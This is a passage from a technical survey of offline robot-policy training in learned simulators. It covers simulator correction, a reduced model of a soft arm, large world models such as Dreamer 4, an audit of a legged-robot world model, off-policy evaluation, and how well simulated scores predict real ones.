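Fitting parameters hardly helped, which suggests that the two simulators differ in form. On the hardest motions, retraining after parameter fitting raised the tracking error from 148 to 165 mm, while the action correction lowered it to 129 mm. Policies retrained with the state correction completed only two thirds of those motions, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A state correction can move the robot anywhere, even to positions that no forces could produce, while the simulator's physics still limits what an action correction can do.

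On the real robot, fast motions overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the team collected 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is difficult to model. Retraining with this correction reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm on a kick that was among the recorded motions, and from 159 to 112 mm on a celebration that was not. The hardware comparison covers two motions and one alternative, the policy before retraining, so it doesn't show whether the correction would beat parameter fitting on the robot itself.

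Correcting actions can't fix every simulator error, because a humanoid's body can move and turn freely in space, and no change to a joint command sets that motion directly. The choice of inputs also matters, as it did for the discrepancy term. In the delay example, a correction that depends only on x(t) and u(t) again leads to the unstable gain of 1.36. The method also needs a working policy on the real robot before it can begin, so it isn't strictly offline.

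### A small model of a soft arm

Correcting a simulator requires a reasonable one to start from, and for soft robots there may not be one. Kaundinya and colleagues found no simulator that faithfully modelled their arm, a 30 cm silicone tube that hangs from its base and bends when air fills its internal chambers. They made one general assumption about how the arm moves, instead of using equations for silicone, and fitted everything else to data.

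The model's structure rests on the assumption that the arm's vibrations die out much faster than the controller changes the air pressures. The arm is then always close to the position where it would come to rest under the current pressures, and a few slow vibrations around that position describe nearly all of its motion. A silicone arm can bend in infinitely many ways, but under this assumption its motion provably settles onto a surface with few dimensions, called an adiabatic spectral submanifold. For this arm, the surface has six dimensions.

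Suppose part of a system closes 90% of the distance to its resting position at each step, and a reduced model treats it as already at rest. If the controller moves the resting position by a distance c per step, the part trails behind by c/0.9, or about 1.1c, so the model's error is proportional to how fast the controller moves the resting position.

Kaundinya and colleagues fitted the model as follows:

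1. Choose 400 random combinations of pressures and hold each for 20 seconds, which takes 2.2 hours, while cameras track the tip and midpoint of the arm.
2. Fit a cubic polynomial that gives the resting position for each combination of pressures.
3. Join each recorded position to the two before it, which supplies the missing information about speed.
4. Fit quadratic polynomials for how the arm approaches rest along the six dimensions, and for converting those dimensions back into positions.

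The resulting model has 6,924 parameters, and fitting it took 5 minutes. For comparison, the team trained a recurrent network with 4.8 million parameters, which took 13 hours, and a transformer with 1.7 million, which took 100 hours. Both followed the design that Li and colleagues used for ANYmal and used the same amount of data, recorded under pressures that varied continuously instead of being held. Two simpler networks predicted so erratically that the team didn't train policies in them.

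Policies trained in the three models then had to move the real arm's tip around a figure of eight and a square, with ten runs per target. The policy from the reduced model had a 40% lower tracking error than the better of the two network-trained policies, averaged over all the targets. It also had a 20% lower error than a controller that used the same reduced model to plan its actions during the run. That controller could update its commands only 50 times a second, while the policy updated its commands 100 times a second.

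Kaundinya and colleagues measured how well the assumption held by dividing the target's average speed by the arm's average speed as it settles. The theory requires this ratio to be much smaller than 1.

| Target | Speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 17.5 mm/s | 0.1 |
| Slow square | 27.5 mm/s | 0.1 |
| Faster square | 1.6 times the slow square | 0.3 |
| Fastest square | 3.2 times the slow square | 0.8 |

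Error rose only slightly with speed, even at 0.8, where the theory's guarantees no longer hold. The assumption constrains the policy as well as the arm, because the model would no longer be accurate if the policy changed the pressures abruptly.

Part of the error came from the valves, which delivered the commanded pressure about 0.3 seconds late and with fluctuations. When the team smoothed the recorded paths to estimate the effect of better valves, the errors of the network-trained policies fell by more than those of the reduced model's policy, so the reduced model's advantage may be smaller on better equipment. The test used the same arm that supplied the data, and the arm touched nothing. Contact would add fast changes that the controller doesn't cause, and the experiment doesn't show how well the model would work with them.

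### Policies trained in large learned simulators

Large networks make few assumptions about the system and learn from much more data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A network with 400 million parameters compresses the video, and another with 1.6 billion predicts the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The system learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy inside the frozen model, with a penalty for moving far from the imitated behaviour.

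The test was to find a diamond within an hour, starting with nothing in a new, randomly generated world. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes and was the first agent trained offline to find a diamond. It made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy built on a general vision-language model and trained to imitate the players. Dreamer 4's predecessor learned by playing the game itself. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of play.

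Human players also tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier model they completed 5, partly because that model kept adding structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into others.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *World4RL*, applied a similar idea to a real robot arm with far less data. For each of six tasks, such as picking up an apple or opening a drawer, they recorded 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by a policy trained to imitate them, and 50 runs of random actions. A video model with 330 million parameters learned to predict the next camera image. They then refined the imitation policy inside this model with reinforcement learning, limiting the randomness of its actions to keep it near the data.

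The refined policies succeeded in 112 of 120 real attempts. The paper reports an average of 68.3% for the imitation policy, but the per-task counts add up to 72 of 120, or 60%. Diffusion policy, a stronger imitation method, succeeded in 106 of 120, which suggests that much of the improvement was possible without a learned simulator. All attempts at a given task started from the same scene.

Both teams guarded against models that are too optimistic. Demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them alone may predict success whatever the policy does. Jiang and colleagues trained their video model partly on failed attempts. When a robot failed to pull a cup in one of their simulated tests, their model predicted the failure, while three other video models predicted success. In the later stages of training, half of Hafner and colleagues' data were sequences in which a player completed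 one of the tasks, but they fitted the dynamics model only to the other half, which they sampled evenly from the log.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch in learned video models, without imitation. The method uses two models because training in a large one takes a lot of computation. The large model generates the rollouts. A small model estimates how a slight change in each action would have changed the return, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the policy. On the humanoid task, this calculation ran 25 times as fast as it would have through the large model, on one graphics processor instead of 128.

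In the three tasks, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position, a four-legged Go2 pushed a cube into a football goal, and a G1 humanoid lifted a box by its soft handle. When the small model also generated the rollouts, the policies failed every real attempt. When a standard algorithm, PPO, trained in the same large models, its policies succeeded in one of ten attempts with the block, four with the cube and one with the box. An accurate simulator was necessary in these tests, but how the policy learned from it also mattered. On the humanoid, a policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the new method in 8, but ten attempts are too few to tell which is better.

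The humanoid's simulator also had errors, which the policy exploited to score highly. In some rollouts the box jumped into the robot's hand, and in others the hand pulled the box towards it from a distance. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the recorded data. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5, so the final policy benefited from online correction.

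| Study | Data | Task | Success in the test | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafner and colleagues | 2,541 hours | Minecraft diamond | 0.7% of 1,000 | New worlds, same game |
| Jiang and colleagues | 150 trajectories per task | Six tabletop tasks | 93% of 120 | Same robot, fixed starting scene |
| Amigo and colleagues | 4 hours | Push a block | 9 of 10 | Same robot, random block position |
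| Amigo and colleagues | 12 hours | Push a cube into a goal | 9 of 10 | Same robot and task |
| Amigo and colleagues | 20.9 hours | Lift a box | 8 of 10 | Same robot and task |

None of these tests changed the dynamics in a controlled way. The new Minecraft worlds had different landscapes but the same rules. On their project page, Amigo and colleagues show the Go2 pushing the cube with a different walking controller underneath the policy, but give no success rate.

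### Whether scale replaces structure

Some researchers expect that a large enough network with enough data will learn the structure of its environment without engineers having to supply any. Dreamer 4 is good evidence for this. Nobody wrote the rules of Minecraft into it, and it learned most of what it knows without needing a record of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept at least 85% of the improvement in prediction that a full record gives. Hand-written simulators also represent objects like the box with the soft handle badly.

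The soft-arm results are evidence against it, at least when data are scarce. The arm had only 2.2 hours of recordings, less than a thousandth of Dreamer 4's, and the smallest model gave the best policy. Kaundinya and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results to the shortage of data. They tested only one amount of data, so they can't say how much more the networks would have needed to catch up.

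A large dataset also has to cover the situations the model must predict. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, that look very different from the main world. A model trained on video of all three, but with actions recorded only in the main world, predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well. A model trained without video of the Nether did poorly there. The humanoid's simulator had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 16.5 hours of data, but the policy still found situations that it modeled poorly.

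The control system with the delay shows a kind of error that no amount of data from the same operators can remove. Suppose a general network receives x(t), u(t) and u(t−1), so it could represent the delay, and the operators always push with u = −0.36x. The next state is really 1.2x(t) + u(t−1) plus noise. But the formula

0.48x(t) − 2u(t) + u(t−1)

gives the same prediction on every logged step, because −2u(t) always equals 0.72x(t) there. A billion steps would give the network no reason to prefer the true formula. The best policy in the wrong model is u(t) = 0.24x(t) + 0.5u(t−1), which pushes away from the target, and on the real system the error ends up growing by 45% per step. An engineer who fixes the growth factor at 1.2 from physics rules this out, since u(t) then has to have a coefficient of zero.

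Varied actions would also rule it out, because even a few random pushes break the link between x(t) and u(t). The robot studies all collected such data on purpose. Kaundinya and colleagues chose the pressures at random, Amigo and colleagues recorded unstructured play, and a third of Jiang and colleagues' real trajectories came from random actions. In two simulated tasks, the refined policies did clearly worse when Jiang and colleagues left the random actions out of the model's training data.

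## Testing a model before trusting its policies

Before deploying a policy trained in a model, an engineer needs to know whether it will work in the target environment. Several checks can help determine this without running the policy there.

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | How well the model predicts the next state from a recorded one | Errors that grow once the model reads its own predictions |
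| Rollout error | How far a long rollout drifts from a recording of the same actions | States that only the new policy visits |
| Calibration | Whether the predicted uncertainty matches the size of the errors | Errors that all the networks share |
| Closed-loop test | Whether a policy with known performance behaves the same way in the model | Behaviour unlike that policy's |
| Off-policy evaluation | The new policy's return, estimated from the log without rollouts | States and actions missing from the log |

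In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action from the model's latest prediction. A rollout-error check replays the recorded actions.

A bad model can pass some of these checks. The fitted model of the delayed control system predicts the next state almost as well as a perfect model would, and it is exact for the operators' policy. Yet training in it picks the unstable gain of 1.36. Rollout error is hard to interpret here because the effects of unrecorded disturbances grow by 20% per step without feedback. After ten steps, even a perfect model that replays the recorded pushes typically misses by 9.2, while guessing that x hasn't changed misses by 3.2.

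### One step ahead and seven seconds ahead

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tried the first four checks on the Robotic World Model, a published dynamics model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, added an uncertainty penalty to this model to make RWM-U. They released their code, one trained model and one recording of 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, split into ten episodes. Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the model on a 2017 laptop and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. Singh trained the new versions on about 8,000 steps, compared with 6 million in the original work.

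The published recipe trains the model on its own 8-step rollouts. The alternative, teacher forcing, trains it to predict each step from the recorded state. Singh trained models both ways, holding out each episode once, and compared their errors on the held-out episodes.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time ahead | 0.02 s | 0.48 s | 2 s | 7.4 s |
| Error of teacher forcing ÷ error of rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

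The model trained with teacher forcing predicted better one step ahead, but the model trained on rollouts predicted much better at 368 steps, and did so on all ten episodes. Policy training uses rollouts of 100 steps, so relying on a one-step check would have meant choosing the wrong training method.

Singh started two copies of a learned simulator from almost identical internal states, gave them the same joint commands, and measured how fast they separated. The gap grew at a rate of 0.61 per second in models trained to predict one step ahead from true states, since that training never requires them to correct their own errors. It shrank at 0.43 per second in models trained on 8-step rollouts and at 1.38 per second in those trained on 32-step rollouts.

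One-step error also failed to show most of the damage from compression. With the smallest 30% of its weights set to zero, a model kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change at one step but 39% at 100 steps, and by 368 steps it was worse than that forecast. Among 57 trained models, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps (a rank correlation of −0.50). Eight-step error was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across 97 models, including compressed copies.

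The audit also found that the released evaluation code fed the model each joint command one step late. This raised the one-step error by 55%, but at 100 steps the effect was too small to separate from noise. Singh noticed the mistake because all twelve commands in the recording are exactly zero whenever the robot resets. No working policy network would output that, so the zeros showed which command belonged to which state.

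### Uncertainty in the right order but the wrong size

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large, on average, as it predicts. If errors are normally distributed, 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction. An uncalibrated estimate can still rank predictions correctly from most to least reliable.

Li and colleagues reported that the disagreement among their five output networks closely follows the prediction error. On their released model, Singh found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two at 100 steps. Part of this arises because both grow along any rollout, but a correlation of 0.42 remained after holding the rollout and the number of steps fixed. However, the disagreement was much too small to match the size of the error, and only 4.6% of outcomes at 100 steps fell within one sigma. To cover 68%, the disagreement would have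 to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368.

Singh traced the shortfall to several causes. The five output networks share one recurrent network, which holds 89% of each ensemble member's parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the information it retains. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five networks at every step, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

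The variance that each network predicts for itself, meant to capture randomness in the robot, is unusable for a different reason. Training draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and minimises its squared distance from the true value y. On average, this loss equals

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the data. Li and colleagues took the low predicted variance as a sign that the robot's dynamics contain little randomness, but this loss would drive it towards zero in any system.

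The correction needed to the predicted uncertainty grows almost fivefold between the first and the hundredth step, so a reward penalty with a single weight λ penalises late errors too weakly compared with early ones. A constant scale error would do no harm, since λ could absorb it. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought one-sigma coverage within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested. Very large errors were still too common, with 84% of outcomes at 100 steps falling within two sigma instead of 95%.

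### Recordings without a fall

To test policies, Singh built a physics model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo, a standard physics engine, and checked it with the policy that Li and colleagues had released. That policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes. Singh then trained new policies inside learned simulators and ran them in the physics model. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes. Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although they earned higher returns during training (3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1 for the policy trained in the released simulator).

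None of the 10,000 recorded steps is a fall, so the part of the model that predicts when an episode ends had no examples to learn from. At most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, they predicted the fall at most 12% of the time. Training therefore did little to discourage movements that would topple a robot, and the policies drifted into them. Their states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the released policy. Error on held-out episodes could not reveal the problem, because those episodes contain no falls either.

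These three simulators had no uncertainty penalty. Singh added one by rebuilding the model with five output networks on the same data. One policy trained in it stood still and another fell in every episode. Singh then generated 6 million steps in the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators from scratch. A policy trained in one of them learned to end its simulated episodes immediately, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Singh later found that these simulators had used the wrong scaling of the state and had trained for only a fraction of one pass over the data, so this result doesn't show that more data can't help.

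### More accurate copies, worse policies

In the last experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released simulator, the only one that had produced walking policies so far, on data from the physics model later used to score the policies. This should have made the simulator match the test more closely. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies for between 5 and 320 steps, trained two or three policies in each, and scored how well the policies followed velocity commands. On this scale, standing still scores 0.07 and the released policy scores 0.94. A copy counted as a failure if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

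All 18 fine-tuned copies predicted held-out physics data better than the original model at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause failure. Choosing the three copies with the lowest one-step or eight-step error would have selected three that failed. Only two copies predicted better than the original at 100 steps ahead.

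The best guide was a closed-loop test, in which Singh ran the released policy inside each simulator and recorded how well it followed its commands and how much the five networks disagreed while it walked. These two measures ranked the 19 simulators (the original and its copies) by the quality of their policies with correlations of about 0.8. The test also revealed a problem with a simulator trained from scratch on the 6 million steps. This simulator predicted the physics data better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the released policy fell in 39% of the simulated episodes inside it and in none inside the released simulator.

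Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. Fine-tuning may have raised the disagreement among the networks, which would have made walking harder to learn with the same λ. If so, the closed-loop test may only measure how far a copy has moved from its original simulator. The experiment can't rule this out because all 19 simulators have the same origin.

The statistical support is also thin. Singh fixed the analysis in advance, and it left the main questions unsettled. For example, 100-step error had a rank correlation of 0.16 with walking, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65. The good result for the closed-loop test came from a secondary analysis. Singh worked alone and tested one robot with one gait on flat ground, using simulated data and a self-built physics model but no hardware. The policies were also immature, and even those trained in the released simulator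 or its lightest compressed copies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes in the main test. The closed-loop test also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

### Estimating the return from the log alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new policy would earn from data that other policies collected. Fitted Q-evaluation is a common version that needs no dynamics model. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action under the policy π, by moving it towards

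r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

for every logged step (s, a, r, s′). The estimate for the policy is the average of Q over starting states. Because the next state always comes from the log, no rollout can drift.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied this to robot arms that act on camera images. On the longest simulated tasks, which last up to 520 steps, its estimated return was off by 5.6%, compared with 54.4% for the best learned simulator. The learned simulators fell further behind as tasks got longer. Each set of ten tasks had 750 logged trajectories, a third of them from partly trained policies. A separate network supplied the rewards by judging from the final image whether the robot had succeeded, and it agreed with the task simulator 97.4% of the time.

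The method still depends on coverage. In the pump log with three lucky fast hours, the estimated return of the policy "always fast" satisfies Q = 2 + 0.9Q, which gives 20, the same wrong answer the faulty model gives. Deng and colleagues also point out that the policy's input must contain everything needed to predict later returns. In the delayed control system, x alone isn't enough because the previous push also affects those returns. The survey *Physical AI* describes a robotic grasping test in which scores from learned Q-values had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success across 15 policies. It concludes that off-policy evaluation can help choose among policies but can't validate behaviour that the logs don't support.

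### Scores in the simulator and on the robot

Many recent studies run the same policies in a learned simulator and on a real robot, then correlate the success rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) did the same with a simulator made by their company, Runway, in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*. Other examples are *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026), which adds touch to the simulated images.

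| Study | Policies | Size of the test | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One, under four kinds of changed scene | Part of the 1,600 real trials | 0.86 |
| Chen and colleagues (Runway) | 8 | 1,450 simulated rollouts | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 matched sessions per policy | 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* | Several | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.88 |
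| *Physical Canvas* | 3 | 60 scenes per policy on each of four tasks | 0.89 (average over tasks) |

These correlations are high, but they support using the simulators to compare policies more than to predict success rates. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator consistently underestimated success, and Runway's team leaves predicting absolute success rates to future work. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to react to the simulator's mistakes. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 across eight policies, but the comparison is with scores from another simulator.

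Having few real trials also limits the evidence. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be from 27% to 73%. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its scores for eight policies with those from *RoboArena* (2025), a shared evaluation that had collected 4,284 real runs, and found that the correlation rose as the number and variety of trials grew.

Simulators trained mainly on successful demonstrations also tend to overrate weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) explains that this can hide the differences between good and bad policies. The missing falls had a similar effect on Singh's simulators. *MiraBench* (2026) altered robot tasks so that they should fail, and one simulator still showed success in 60% of the clips, while another never did. Adding failures to the training data doesn't always solve the problem. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), it cut the optimism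 by 12 points, but partly by lowering the predicted value of actions that really succeed.

The look of a simulated video is an unreliable guide to these errors. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether simulated rollouts ended as the real ones had. Measures of how well objects kept their appearance agreed closely with these judgements, but a measure of background stability correlated negatively with them (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves scores well on it. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some simulators reversed the real ranking of two robot policies when they generated each prediction in 2 computing steps instead of 10.

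### What a correlation guarantees

In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) asks how much performance an engineer can lose by choosing the policy that scores best in a simulator, given only the published correlation r and the number of policies K. In the worst case over all possible score tables, the correlation guarantees nothing unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K. With 15 policies, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing. None of 51 correlations from eleven robotics papers guarantees a choice within five percentage points of the best policy, and the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points.

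Many of these papers also report a more informative statistic, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps. Runway's study reports a correlation of 0.95 and a rank violation of 0.033 for eight policies. By Viola's formulas, the correlation limits the loss to 62 points out of 100, and the rank violation limits it to 13 if no policies tie for the top simulated score.

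Worst cases include simulators that nobody would build, and random errors usually do much less harm. But Viola also found real losses with SIMPLER, a physics simulator that reproduces real test scenes. SIMPLER's scores, averaged over several visual styles, had a correlation of 0.83 with real results. Even so, choosing the best-scoring policy for each task would have lost 19.7 points on average, twice as much as using the single best policy for every task.

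These guarantees cover only the policies tested. For example, if an engineer validates the fitted model of the delayed control system with four cautious policies, the guarantees apply only to those four.

| Gain | Average x² in the fitted model | Average x² on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The model ranks all four correctly, and the correlation is above 0.99. Training in the same model still picks the gain of 1.36, which is unstable on the real system. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits the simulator's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing a simulator by checking whether training finds ways to exploit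 it. For the control system, that means trying the gain of 1.36, or smaller gains leading up to it, on the real system under supervision. At a gain of 0.8, the model predicts an average x² of 1.5, but the real average is 5.

### Benchmarks whose test is the simulator that made the data

Most evidence for offline methods comes from D4RL, which uses the same simulator to generate the logged data and to test the policies. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that, before D4RL standardised such logs, researchers commonly made them by training an expert online and keeping its training data or trajectories from selected stages.

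On the standard robot tasks, the recorded state and action determine the next state. A large enough network can therefore represent the true dynamics, and any remaining error comes from too little data in some region. D4RL scores measure how well a method copes with such gaps, but they are almost no use for judging how it copes with a model that cannot represent the true dynamics. ODRL alters the target robot, but the recorded state is still complete.

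Benchmark practice also hides the difficulty of choosing a policy without running it in the real environment. For their regenerated D4RL data, Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run, and finding it requires running policies in the test environment. An engineer who could do that freely would have little need for offline training.

A more informative test would separate the form of the error from its size:

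1. Collect the log in one environment and score the policies in a second that differs in form, for instance through a delay, an unrecorded variable or another contact model. Don't tell the people who train the policies what the difference is.
2. Add a third environment in which only a parameter has changed, by an amount that gives the model the same one-step error under the logging policy.
3. Repeat both with mismatches of several sizes, starting from zero.
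4. Choose every setting from the log alone, including when to stop training.
5. Record the results of the pre-deployment checks before scoring any policy, so that the experiment tests the checks too.
6. Include the policy that collected the log and a policy trained directly in the target, to show how much there was to lose and gain.

The second step matters because model errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Suppose the engineer's model of the control system has b = 1 and no delay. The model's squared one-step error, beyond the random disturbance, averages 0.16 whether the real system has the delay or has no delay and a b of about 0.68. The policy trained in the model, u = −1.2x, keeps the average x² at about 1.2 on the system with the smaller b, but on the delayed system x² grows without limit. A benchmark that only changed b would give this policy a nearly perfect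 score.

Singh's audit has some of these features, since its policies trained in a learned simulator and ran in a separately built physics model. But nobody knows how much of the difference between the two is in their form. The mismatch is real on hardware, but an engineer can't set its size, and comparing policies takes many trials. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 runs of each policy.
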